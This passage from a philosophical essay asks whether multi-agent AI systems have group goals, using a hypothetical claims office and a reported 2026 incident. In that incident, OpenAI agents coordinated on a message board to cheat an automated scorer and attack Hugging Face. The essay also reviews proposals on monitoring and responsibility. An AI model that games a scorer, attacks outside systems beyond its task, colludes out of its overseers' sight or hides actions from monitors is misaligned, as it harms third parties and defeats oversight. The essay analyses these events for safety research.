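A more basic problem for the dispute about group goals is that synergy can exist without a goal. The staircase light's two switches carry as much synergy about the light as two switches can, but nobody would say that they want the light on. The two desks carry synergy about payment whether or not the office is trying to avoid paying. Riedl cautions against reading sophisticated cognition or consciousness into his results, noting that synergy can arise among simple learning agents and in the way things spread from person to person.

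The guessing groups had a goal because each agent was prompted to help the group reach the target. The groups developed a division of labor on their own, with some agents regularly guessing high and others low. Both individualists and their opponents can accept that this behavior emerged in pursuit of an assigned goal.

To look for an emergent goal, a researcher could give each agent a private target for its own guess and say nothing about the total. If the total kept returning to a value that no prompt mentioned, the researcher could force some agents to guess higher and see how the others reacted. The private targets might explain why the total kept returning to that value, but they would be a poor explanation if the other agents moved away from their own targets to restore it. The voting simulation by Jørgensen and colleagues tested how groups respond to interventions, but its members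 weren't language models.

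## Whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had a collective goal

In these experiments, researchers decided who belonged to each group and what it was for. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI formed a group that nobody had planned, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how these agents organized themselves. Two of the investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, which both study risks from advanced AI.

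OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant them to work in isolation. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one particular weakness and bring back hidden data as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into in the required way, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. One of them found a place to leave messages for other agents and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By July 13, five days after the first message, the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

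The agents wanted the automated scorer to pass them on tasks they couldn't do, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn there how the scorer worked. They believed it would check how they had obtained their answers, but it didn't, so many of them could have passed with answers they already had.

### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the message board began, an agent joined with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger remaining budget, so it could work much longer. The founder shared its notes with the newcomer, which became the main coordinator of several projects. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often delegated parts of the work.

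Wijk and colleagues estimate that this coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Its share fell from about 20 percent on July 9 to about 5 percent by July 11, when other coordinators were leading the attack. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The sample is small, so the true share of agents could plausibly be anywhere from a sixth to a half.

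The agents also developed rules for sharing files and equipment. An agent could own a file, ask others to hold off, veto a plan or tell others to stop. In one team, a shared file disappeared and its owner stopped replying. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to put it back, because only the owner was supposed to write to that location. The teammate considered how another member had handled a similar delay, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it.

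At other times the rules failed. One agent gave others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead when none did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent complaining that another was blocking its work and had ignored requests to pause.

Nobody designed these arrangements as a whole. When the board became crowded, one agent created a mailbox for its own messages, but no other agent ever wrote to it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and others copied it.

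### Sacrifice and refusal

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to find things out for the others. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and asked them to try experiments that could end their runs. One volunteer said it would try an experiment and report back, but it never reported back. The others concluded that its run was over and warned against repeating the attempt.

Many volunteers thought they had little to lose, because they had already seen the answer to their task and expected the scorer to fail them for it. One of these agents still had a very large budget and at first objected that the experiment would ruin its chances. After others urged it on, it reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and agreed. Another agent had promised to run a risky experiment but tried to delay it by two hours. When a fellow agent told it that the result would help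 hundreds of others and asked it to keep its promise, it decided to go ahead, partly out of fairness. The investigators did not confirm that it ran the experiment.

Not every agent accepted such a risk. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment prepared to run it on itself, then decided not to. It estimated that the experiment would help in fewer than 5 percent of cases and that the risk to its own task might be more than 20 percent.

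Refusing to join the attack seems to have been rarer. Of 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, over 90 percent quickly joined, although many recognized that doing so was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused altogether because it judged the activity malicious. Another kept taking part but avoided actions that could have disrupted Hugging Face's computers. The investigators searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behavior that didn't include refusal, so other agents may have refused too.

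Agents also occasionally restrained one another. One asked the board for consent before emailing a stranger to request access to a private dataset. Another agent, which had probably joined the attack itself, vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent obeyed.

### How far to trust the evidence

The investigators had only six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". They warn that these agents may have exaggerated how well the attackers coordinated. Most of the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model that about 5 percent of the agents in the attack also used. The figures for assignments and motives are therefore rough estimates. The attackers' messages are firmer evidence, although an agent's written reasoning may not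 reveal what caused its behavior.

OpenAI chose the period for the investigation, agreed on its seven questions with the investigators, and could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators also couldn't run experiments on the internal research model that about 95 percent of the agents used, so they could only study what had already happened.

The group was also very different from the claims office. Nobody had set it up as an organization, given it a task or appointed its managers, and the investigators followed it for only a few days. We can't infer from it how a company's agents would behave after months of working under human direction.

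### Individuals who wanted the same thing

If only individuals have goals, the natural explanation is that each agent had its own reason to join. One of the investigators' AI agents classified the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that most had more than one.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
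| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Access or equipment that agents could share | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment or the division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the collective | 21 |

A general way to fool the scorer would help every agent with an impossible task, and one agent could use it without leaving less for the rest. This explains well why so many agents joined so quickly. Chimpanzees scramble for the monkey after a hunt because only some of them can have it. The agents had nothing like that to compete for, so we can learn little from their cooperation about whether they shared a goal or just had similar ones.

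The risky experiments are more informative, because an agent whose run ended couldn't use what the others learned. Self-interest explains why one agent withdrew after comparing its risk with the likely benefit. It also seems to explain how recruiters chose volunteers. If agents had simply put the group first, recruiters would have had less reason to point out that the volunteers had nothing to lose.

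But an agent with nothing to lose still needs a reason to help. An agent that cared only about its own task could have kept looking for an unlikely way to finish it, or given up. To explain the volunteers, an individualist has to add that some agents wanted to help others. This is plausible, since OpenAI trains its models to work together on some tasks and believes that the unauthorized communication grew out of that training. The sacrifices may also matter less if copies of one model aren't separate individuals.

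Explaining the volunteers' sacrifices by altruism would be circular if those sacrifices were the only evidence of altruism. Researchers could test for it independently by putting a single agent in a different setting and seeing whether it gives up its own chance of success to help a stranger. If it does, the individualist can explain the sacrifices by a disposition the volunteers already had.

Individualists can explain the refusal more easily. The agent that declined apparently applied its own standard, even though others were joining. If it ran on the same model as most of them, their shared training can't fully explain the agents' behavior, and chance or the messages it read may have made the difference.

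### A coalition held together by exchange

If the agents formed a coalition, as Cyert and March say firms do, we would expect to find bargains between them, and there were some. According to OpenAI, agents offered their expertise in exchange for help elsewhere. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that offered to run a monitoring process for a second if it did the same in return, and the second accepted. The coalition theory also fits how many agents kept to one part of the work, and how attention moved between projects as new opportunities appeared.

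However, explicit trades were a very small part of the activity on the board. Agents usually shared discoveries without asking for anything. The investigators also noticed no free-riding, such as agents working only on their own tasks while encouraging others to do work that would help everyone. In a coalition held together by exchange, we would expect some members to try to get more than they gave.

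A defender of the coalition theory could say that the agents exchanged favors indirectly. Each added its discoveries to a common stock and took what it needed, so they didn't have to negotiate every favor. This explains less well why an agent would help when it is about to end its run than when it has days left, since no one can return the favor after the run ends. When the agent that had tried to delay its experiment hesitated, the other agent appealed to its promise and to the benefit for others, without offering it anything in return.

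The agent that refused to join also fits Simon's account poorly. On that account, participants leave an organization when it no longer offers them enough. This agent objected to what the others were doing, and there is no sign that a better offer would have changed its mind. The agent that vetoed the email doesn't seem to have been bargaining either, because it asked for nothing in return.

The main coordinator wrote of a "broad coalition", but the agents it organized had mostly the same aims. When they clashed, it was often over who could use a file or a machine. Cyert and March's theory is about how people with conflicting aims run a firm together, and these agents had much less conflict to resolve.

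### A group agent

The sacrifices are among the easiest facts to explain for those who think that some groups are agents in their own right. If the group had a goal that its members were serving, we would expect some of them to give up their own chances for it. One volunteer reasoned that it "should obey collective". OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began pursuing whatever might be useful to the group.

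The board also let projects outlast the agents working on them. Early experiments on the scorer lapsed after July 9, and the main coordinator later assigned new agents to continue them. After several failures, one volunteer obtained part of the information they wanted, with help from other agents. Someone who knew only that the group was trying to understand the scorer could have predicted that the work would continue, without knowing which agents would do it.

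It is harder to say how the group formed its views. List and Pettit require an agent to be reasonably consistent, and their best examples have a procedure that turns members' judgments into a decision. The board had no such procedure. Any agent could announce a plan, set a deadline for vetoes or issue a veto, and the others could ignore any of these. OpenAI calls the group a "complex and amorphous collective" and says it was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

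A member's refusal to take part doesn't count much against the group being an agent, since an employee can also refuse to take part in something a company is doing. The vetoed email is more revealing because it suggests that the group could sometimes hold its members to a decision. But the veto depended on one agent being willing to ask and another being willing to object, and the group continued to attack a company without its consent.

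Even if the group was an agent, it doesn't illustrate the warning that a group could have a goal none of its members has. Its members wanted to fool the scorer, and some also wanted to help the collective. But nobody had assigned either goal, and an agent that never found the board couldn't have wanted to help the collective there. OpenAI lists agents adopting goals from one another among the patterns that contributed to the incident. This is evidence that a group can change what its members pursue, a claim individualists can accept.

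Early on July 12, many agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably stopped them. If the group's goal didn't depend on particular members, we would expect others to take over. By July 13 another agent was coordinating work, and many of the remaining agents had returned to an earlier project. But activity had fallen sharply, and the attack hadn't produced the information the agents were looking for, so we can't tell how much the loss of the coordinators mattered.

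A clearer test would have been to tell some agents that the scorer would accept the answers they already had. If they had submitted those answers and left, their own tasks would explain most of what they had done. If they had stayed to help agents that still expected to fail, they would have shown a goal beyond their own tasks, though each agent might still have had that goal individually.

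## What the dispute changes in predicting drift

The investigators at OpenAI could study only what the agents had already done, but an insurer could experiment on its own claims office. The rival views of group goals lead to different predictions about how the office would respond to interference, and four tests could bring out these differences. The tests are inferred from the views, not proposed by the people who hold them, and nobody has run them on an office like this one.

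### Four tests for the claims office

Suppose again that the insurer has twenty such offices. For each test, it changes ten chosen at random and leaves the other ten alone for comparison.

The managers could limit the office to one request for documents per claim, then measure claimants' total wait. Suppose repeated requests had added 12 days to the average wait. If nothing replaces them, the wait will fall by 12 days. If it falls by only 3, the office has added 9 days another way, perhaps by answering letters later.

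They could also replace every agent's language model and keep the roles, instructions and scores. If the return rate soon goes back to 35 percent, the old model's dispositions probably weren't the cause. Erasing the notes in half of these offices would help, because the new agents could pick up the old ones' habits from their notes. The result is hard to predict. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a new model version can fundamentally change how a whole group of agents behaves.

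A third option is to keep the agents and change the decision procedure. At present any desk can send a file back alone, so the office would return 35 percent of files if each desk independently returned 13.4 percent. If all three desks instead voted on every file, and a file went back only when at least two wanted more documents, the rate would drop to about 5 percent even if no agent behaved differently. The managers should therefore compare the new rate with 5 percent rather than 35, and if it climbs well above 5, something in the office has adapted.

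Finally, the managers could make two supposed goals conflict. The office might be trying to pay less or to pay late, and so far delay has served both goals. The insurer could start paying claimants so much interest on late claims that delay costs more than it saves, and charge that interest to a head-office account that every agent can see but no desk's score includes. The office would then speed up if its goal were to pay less, but not if its goal were to pay late.

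| Test | An individualist expects | A coalition theorist expects | List and Pettit would expect | Someone who thinks the office wants to pay less expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block repeated requests | Delay returns only where an agent's score or disposition favors it | Delay returns until each desk reaches its target | Delay returns if the office has adopted it as a policy | The savings return by any open route, even one that no score rewards |
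| Replace the model | The rate changes if the old model's dispositions caused it | Little changes while the targets stay the same | Little changes if the new agents reach the same judgments | Little changes |
| Require two desks to agree | The rate falls unless agents have a reason to adapt | The rate depends on new bargains between desks | The office reaches new conclusions from the same judgments | The office finds another way to save money |
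| Make delay cost more than it saves | Little changes, because no score includes the cost | Little changes until someone misses a target | The office does whatever its procedure ranks higher | Delays fall |

The predictions in the last column follow from using Dennett's approach to attribute one particular goal. If they failed, he could drop that goal and keep the approach. The other positions are somewhat flexible too. For example, an individualist who finds that a new model doesn't change the rate can explain the rate by the scores.

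### Why blocking a route says most about a goal

Blocking a route tests most directly whether the office has a goal, because it checks whether the office adapts in the way Miehling and colleagues require for functional agency. When managers limit requests, they change which actions cause delay, but delay still saves as much money as before. An office whose goal is to save money should look for new ways to do so.

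The other tests answer different questions. Replacing the model helps locate the cause of the delays, whether or not that cause is a goal. Changing the procedure shows how the office turns its agents' judgments into decisions, and the fall from 35 to 5 percent follows from arithmetic alone.

Knowing a procedure's predictable effects can be useful without any reference to goals. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes groups of agents that estimated probabilities in different ways. When agents criticized one another's estimates, a minority view collapsed. When they worked in sequence, later agents gave a confident answer without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance. The paper suggests that we could predict such failures from a group's specification alone, although each example comes from a single case.

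Setting two goals against each other has a different weakness. One of them always seems to win, even if the office has neither. An office that wants to pay late wouldn't speed up when delay becomes expensive, but neither would one whose desks only follow their own scores. The test is better for choosing between goals once there is evidence that the office has one.

Delays can return after managers block one way of causing them because each desk is still acting to improve its own score, so their return doesn't prove that the organization has a goal. For example, a payment agent that can no longer ask for documents may take longer to query an invoice, because postponing a payment helps its score.

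Before the test, the managers should therefore work out how much delay the scores alone would restore. If they expect 4 days from the payment desk and the office restores 9, the scores don't explain the other 5. The best evidence for a goal would be assessors bringing back the insurer's savings when their scores gave them a reason not to. For example, they might begin to refuse claims they judged valid, which would raise their own error rate.

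How quickly the savings return also matters. If the insurer copies notes from its cheapest offices every quarter, the copying could restore the savings too, but not within a week.

### When a full model of the office is available

The dispute doesn't matter for prediction if the insurer can run a complete copy of the office. It could duplicate the models, instructions, notes, scores and tools, give the copy a month of past claims, and impose the limit on requests there first. If the wait in the copy falls by 3 days, an individualist and someone who thinks the office has its own goal should both expect the wait in the real office to fall by about 3 days, even if they disagree about why.

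An AI-run organization is much easier to copy for testing than a human firm, which can't duplicate its staff. In *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) call for simulations in which researchers can study how interaction changes what agents pursue, before such groups become too complex to control. The insurer's copy of its claims office would need simulated claimants who lose patience about as often as real ones. The insurer would also have to run the copy many times, because language models choose their outputs partly at random.

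### When nobody can run that model

Jørgensen and colleagues give three reasons to model a group as a single agent, and each describes a situation where a detailed model isn't enough.

The detailed model may require too much computation. With 400 claims a day and three desks, a simulated year takes 438,000 runs of an agent. Comparing ten policies, with twenty repetitions each, takes nearly 88 million. A simpler model, in which a single office weighs savings against complaints, could give a rough answer almost immediately.

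The insurer may also lack information about the agents that affect its office. It might rent its assessors' model from a company that changes it without notice, or its agents might deal with a repair firm's agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies teams whose agents work for different principals and keep private information. An insurer can still observe how its own office responds to a repair firm's agents, even though it can't copy what they know.

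The third reason is that a detailed model may not be able to predict what happens under new conditions. Suppose a regulator is considering a rule that insurers must decide every claim within 30 days. To simulate the office under that rule, we would need the instructions and scores its agents would then have, which the managers haven't written yet. Someone who thinks the office wants to pay less can already predict more refusals. An individualist who assumes that the present scores will stay can predict fewer, because wrongful refusals count against assessors. These forecasts would lead the regulator to different decisions, and the result of blocking a route would be the best guide to which forecast to trust.

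Managers might try to avoid the choice by relying on the office's record, which seems useful for predicting routine errors but may not work for drift. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) aims to show that a fixed group of agents often fails in the same few ways, so past failures help predict new ones. An office that drifts isn't fixed, because its agents' notes keep changing, and its future failures may not resemble its past ones.

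### How well researchers can trace failures to agents

An individualist who can't simulate the whole office could still look for the agent responsible for each failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models can do this. The test used 184 failures from 127 groups of agents that had tried to answer real-world questions. Three experts spent 84 hours in total identifying the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which it made the decisive error, and they were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their annotations.

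An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. When a run contained several such errors, Zhang and colleagues counted the earliest. GPT-4o was most accurate at naming the agent when it read the whole record at once, and most accurate at finding the step when it read one step at a time. Random guessing would have found the right agent about 21 percent of the time and the right step about 12 percent. The model was barely better than chance at finding the step, and on the longest records, which ran to 130 steps, it almost never found the right one.

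Later work has improved on these results. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that the earlier records contained what agents wrote but not what they read, and judge that at least 21 percent of those failures can't be reliably traced from such records. They collected 220 new failures with full records and also tried re-running the system from the suspected step. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) re-examined the earlier failures with newer models in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*.

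| Study | Failures and method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o, best method for each measure | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | New failures, full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | New failures, full records and re-runs | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Claude Opus 5, short records | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Claude Opus 5, long records | 82.1% | 35.7% |

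The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the failures and the available information differ. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are also consistent with a test on only 63 short records and 28 long ones, so one long record would change the result for long records by 3.6 points. Even so, a good current model can usually name an agent but misses the step in about half of short cases and most long ones.

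Some of the misses may be reasonable answers. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently examined 289 records disagreed about which step caused the failure in up to about 60 percent of cases. One expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another sees nothing wrong with writing code first. The paper concludes that several attributions can be valid at once.

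Blame can also depend on roles. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, if one agent invents a fact and another agent whose job is to check facts lets it through, the checker is responsible. This is a sensible rule for repairing a system, but it means we can't tell which agent is responsible without first describing the organization.

For predicting drift, error totals may matter more than single cases. Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their methods matched the experts in identifying which agent failed most often in a well-known five-agent system. Similarly, an insurer could use a method that is often wrong about particular files to learn which desk causes most of the company's errors.

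But a claims office can drift without any file going obviously wrong. Each request for a receipt may be defensible, and withdrawing one of them would leave the return rate at 35 percent. The definition of a decisive error also assumes that correcting one step makes the later steps go correctly. In the claims office, an assessor might return a file that a corrected intake agent had let through. Re-running the real agents after a correction could reveal this.

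Studies of what goes wrong, rather than which agent caused it, also suggest looking beyond single agents. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorted failures in 1,642 records into 14 types. About 44 percent involved the design of the system, such as agents that disobeyed the task's specification. Another 32 percent involved poor coordination, such as agents that ignored one another's input, and 24 percent involved inadequate checking. Changing one system's workflow improved its success rate by 9.4 percent.

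In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 3,211 failed runs in which agents exchanged answers over several rounds. They found that isolated first-round mistakes mattered less than failures to correct errors or reach a sound consensus, and that many problems appeared only after agents saw one another's answers. Yet according to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), methods for diagnosing failures mostly rely on the record of a run without explicitly accounting for which agents can communicate with which.

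### Two ways to misread the office

An observer may see a purpose in side effects that have merely accumulated. Suppose that a year ago each desk independently returned 3.5 percent of the files it received, and that each now returns 13.4 percent. Together, these small increases raise the office's rate from 10 to 35 percent. No agent has to malfunction for this to happen. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that accidents can arise from interactions among controllers even when every component works as designed.

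Suppose the managers bring the intake desk back to 3.5 percent. If the increases had merely accumulated, the office's rate would fall to about 28 percent, and correcting all three desks would end the problem. An observer who believed that the office was determined to delay would expect the other desks to make up the difference, and might mistakenly advise the managers not to bother.

The opposite mistake is to miss an organization that compensates for every correction. In that case, the assessors and payment agents would each start returning about 18 percent of files, and the total would stay at 35 percent. If the managers then corrected the assessors as well, the payment desk would have to return about 30 percent to keep the total unchanged. A review of each corrected desk would show that the correction had worked. Tracing returned files to agents would point to intake, then the assessors,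 then the payment desk. Each of these findings could be correct without helping to predict what would happen next.

Anyone who checks the desks one at a time risks this mistake, but individualists can avoid it by studying how the desks react to one another. Compensation also doesn't have to come from a goal of the whole office, because the desks might be responding to a shared target.

The kinds of failure researchers have recorded so far give some reason to suspect side effects first. Cemri and colleagues sort failures into three broad categories, none of which is for groups that pursue a goal nobody gave them. But they were classifying failures at assigned tasks, so their results are weak evidence of how often an organization compensates for corrections over several months.

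With 400 claims a day, the insurer would need only about a week to tell a return rate of 28 percent from one of 35 percent. The other desks could take longer to compensate, because the agents learn from notes that accumulate file by file. If the managers stopped measuring after a week, they might record a success just before the other desks began to make up the difference.

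## What the dispute changes in preventing drift and assigning responsibility

An insurer that has tested its claims office still has to decide what to change. Each view of group goals suggests a different place to start.

| View | Remedy it favors | In the claims office |
|---|---|---|
| Only individuals have goals | Better-trained members | Train the models behind the desks to ask only for documents that affect the decision |
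| A firm is a coalition | New scores and bargaining terms | Score every desk partly on how long claimants wait, and give the head of customer service a say in the scores |
| Some groups are agents | A new decision procedure | Return a file only if two desks agree that a document is missing and that the decision depends on it |
| Goals are whatever predicts conduct | Evaluation and correction of the whole organization | Track the total wait, and change several desks together until it stays down |

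These pairings follow fairly naturally from the views, but they aren't exclusive. For example, an individualist who counts scores as part of an agent's situation can also recommend new scores.

Some evidence supports better training, since a newer model nearly closed the ethics gap between AI teams and single agents in two of the three kinds of task. But an insurer that rents its models may be unable to retrain them. Retraining also doesn't remove the incentive to put off doubtful claims if the assessor still loses points for wrong decisions.

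New scores are quicker to introduce, but they can replace one problem with another. If the office rewards both speed and low payouts, a quick refusal scores well on both. Managers would also have to check refusals, perhaps by counting how many a human reviewer overturns. A new voting procedure would stop one desk from returning a file for the sake of its own score, but it wouldn't affect slow replies, which nobody votes on. Tracking the total wait would reveal any kind of delay, but it wouldn't show managers what to change.

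Some remedies should be acceptable to every side. Suppose the insurer automatically pays any claim that the office hasn't decided within 30 days, and a person reviews a sample of refusals. An individualist can say that the deadline stops a payment agent from postponing a payment indefinitely. A coalition theorist can call the deadline a new constraint, and List and Pettit can call it part of the procedure. Someone who thinks the office wants to pay less can welcome a rule that limits every kind of delay. All of them should also accept measuring the total wait.

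The views still differ over when to stop. If the delay shrinks after the managers change the scores, an individualist may consider the problem solved. Someone who suspects the office has a goal would keep measuring for months and, if the delay kept returning, might advise the insurer to erase the notes and rebuild the office. This would be expensive, so it makes sense to try the cheaper remedies first.

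Different people would also have to carry out each remedy. A model's developer usually trains it, while the insurer's managers choose the scores. Each therefore has a reason to favor an explanation in which the other is at fault.

### An organization designed to check its members

Two proposals from 2026 rely mainly on an organization's structure. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) starts from the fact that human institutions don't assume their members are reliable. They separate duties, audit accounts and ask referees to review papers. Waites applied the same principle to a system of seven AI agents that writes documents.

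Three of the agents do most of the drafting and checking. The Composer drafts a text from source documents. The Corroborator checks the draft against the sources and sends it back if it finds an unsupported claim. The Critic then scores the draft from 0 to 100 without seeing the sources, and a draft that scores below 85 usually goes back too. Waites wanted the Critic to judge whether the text would convince a reader who knows only what is on the page. The Critic can't look at the sources because it doesn't have the software function that retrieves them, whereas a human referee might break a rule against looking.

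Waites ran 474 small projects, of which 69 percent were completed, at an average cost of $0.29 each. The Corroborator rejected 381 of the 733 documents it checked. In 98 projects with complete scores, the Critic's score rose by an average of 25 points from the first draft to the last.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Waites takes the roughly even split between rejections and acceptances as a sign of genuine quality control, but deciding by coin flip would also reject about half. No panel of experts checked the verdicts. The procedure also accounts for part of the rise in scores, because drafts that score too low go back for revision until they pass.

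In one project, the Composer had to summarize the themes of a literature review, but its only source was a list of search results. The Corroborator rejected the first draft, which invented themes, and the second, which asked for clarification. The third draft, a plain bibliography, was accurate but scored only 28. In the fourth, the Composer refused to invent a synthesis and offered four alternatives, and this draft scored 85. A fifth scored 92.

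Waites says nobody had instructed the system to behave this way or given an individual agent an incentive to. But the Composer's prompt explicitly forbade fabrication, and the Critic scored the refusal three times as high as the bibliography. An individualist can explain the refusal as one agent following its instructions and responding to feedback.

Waites accepts that he hasn't shown the structure caused the results. He didn't compare the system with a single agent, or with a Critic that was only told not to consult the sources. All the agents ran on Claude 4.5 models under continuous human supervision, and the system drafted the paper about itself.

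The design doesn't require an organization to have goals of its own. Waites assumes only that agents make mistakes and that others can catch those mistakes if they have the right information. The insurer could apply the same idea by hiding the size of each claim from its assessors, who can often judge whether a policy covers a loss without knowing the amount. The assessors then couldn't single out large claims for delay, whether the tendency to do so came from their model, their scores or the office as a whole.

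But dividing information can also make drift worse, as it seems to have done in the AI consultancies whose agents had narrow tasks. One important difference may be the power to stop work. The Corroborator and the Critic could each send a draft back, whereas members of the consultancies could ignore a colleague's objection.

### Incentives and system-wide agreement

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) put more weight on incentives. They propose a governance graph, a mathematical description of who can act, what others can observe, which actions are penalized, and how to record and review the evidence. Monitors would watch the agents as they work, and rewards and sanctions would make obeying the rules each agent's best choice.

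Suppose an intake agent gains 2 points by requesting a document it doesn't need, and managers check one request in ten. The penalty for a needless request has to exceed 20 points, because the agent will escape it nine times out of ten. If managers check half of all requests, a penalty of just over 4 points is enough.

This works only if the agent responds to points, which depends on its instructions and training. Pierucci and colleagues expect capable models to develop goals that their developers didn't intend, and to treat safety instructions as optional when they conflict with those goals. Such a model would have something to lose from a sanction, but it would also have a reason to hide its actions from the monitors, so the checks have to be good enough to detect the concealment.

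Their proposal doesn't need group goals either. They cite simulated markets in which language-model agents divided up products or competed less without being told to collude. They attribute the harm to the combined effect of each agent successfully pursuing the goal it had. This explanation is close to Jensen and Meckling's picture of a firm as something like a market, and it assumes a lot about the members' goals but nothing about the organization's.

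*Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) also argues that aligning each agent isn't enough. Two agents may differ in how they interpret the same warning to slow down, and a planning group's decision may depend on which agent speaks first. An agent may also accept another agent's invented fact and pass it on. Hu and colleagues looked at ten kinds of application, including software development and financial trading, and judged that nine had only partial means of securing agreement and that none had adequate protection against attacks.

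Under one proposal, developers would aim for agreement across the whole system, both among the agents and with human values. People would have a defined job at each of four stages. Regulators would turn ethical principles into specifications during design, experts would build in checks during development, and evaluators would test the system's performance at deployment. After that, human monitors would watch for emergent patterns while AI moderators handled routine supervision.

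Agreement among agents is not a safeguard in itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face agreed well enough to divide the work, and three desks could easily agree on a policy of delay. Hu and colleagues identify part of this problem, warning that agents tend to conform to a mistaken consensus. Agreement with human values therefore has to come first, and the monitors have to assess it for the office as a whole. They can do this without believing that the office wants anything, because they compare its conduct with goals that people set.

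Hu and colleagues use "responsibility" to mean a system's capacity to stay aligned with human values while it works. Claimants who have lost money are likely to use the word differently, to ask who should compensate them.

### List's condition for high-stakes uses

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List compares corporations with autonomous AI systems. Both can pursue goals and affect people's lives, and neither is an individual human being. He suggests that a group agent is a kind of AI system that runs on people instead of electronics. An office full of AI agents would be both a group agent and an AI system if it counted as an agent.

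Both can also leave what philosophers call a responsibility gap. This happens when an entity that we don't hold responsible causes harm that a person would have been responsible for, and nobody else is fully responsible. List gives the example of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but no individual's legal responsibility seemed to match the scale of the harm.

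It would be convenient to fill such gaps by blaming the group. But List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, points out that wanting someone to blame doesn't show that the group is to blame. If a crowd stampedes because of a freak combination of movements and nobody did anything wrong, there may be no responsibility to assign. For an entity to be responsible, List requires that it:

- can make moral judgments about its choices and act on them;
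- has, or can reasonably get, the information it needs to make those judgments;
- has control over what it chooses.

A corporation might meet the first condition through its ethics committee or compliance department. The claims office probably wouldn't, because it has no procedure for asking whether the delays are wrong, even though its records contain the return rate and its agents could stop sending so many files back. It would fail the first condition even if it had a goal of avoiding payment. Hedahl (2013), in *The collective fallacy*, similarly argues that a group can act in a way we can't reduce to its members' actions and still not be a moral agent.

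List recommends that regulators allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to bear responsibility or their legal representatives take it on in full. Insurance or other assets might be needed to cover compensation. If a regulator counted insurance claims as high-stakes, the insurer could either give the office a panel with the authority to judge its conduct and stop it, or accept strict liability, which means paying for harm whether or not anyone was at fault. Strict liability is much easier to arrange.

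Da Silva (2022) replies in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability* that List's condition is too demanding. Nobody knows how to build a moral AI system, and waiting for one could deprive people of great benefits. A medical system that cannot make moral judgments might still diagnose illness more accurately than doctors do. Regulators can check its performance and take it off the market if it becomes dangerous.

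Da Silva also thinks strict liability can be unfair because, if nobody is fully responsible for a harm, making one person pay for all of it assigns that person too much responsibility. Some members of a corporation agree to answer for it when they take their posts, but he sees no equally suitable person to answer for an AI system that keeps changing after its developers release it. He prefers no-fault insurance in cases such as medical AI, because it would compensate patients without holding anyone liable.

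His first objection seems right about the claims office. If it paid valid claims quickly and made few mistakes, claimants would be better off than with a slow human office, even if no agent in it could make a moral judgment. A regulator could monitor its payment times much as a medical regulator monitors a diagnostic tool.

The objection about fairness is less convincing here. The insurer set up the office, chose its scores and keeps whatever the office saves, so it is an obvious candidate to pay. Da Silva could accept this, since he thinks the most plausible form of strict liability for AI just applies the existing rules for companies. No-fault insurance would also compensate the claimants, but the insurer would have little financial reason to shorten its delays unless longer delays raised its premiums.

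### Blaming the office or the people behind it

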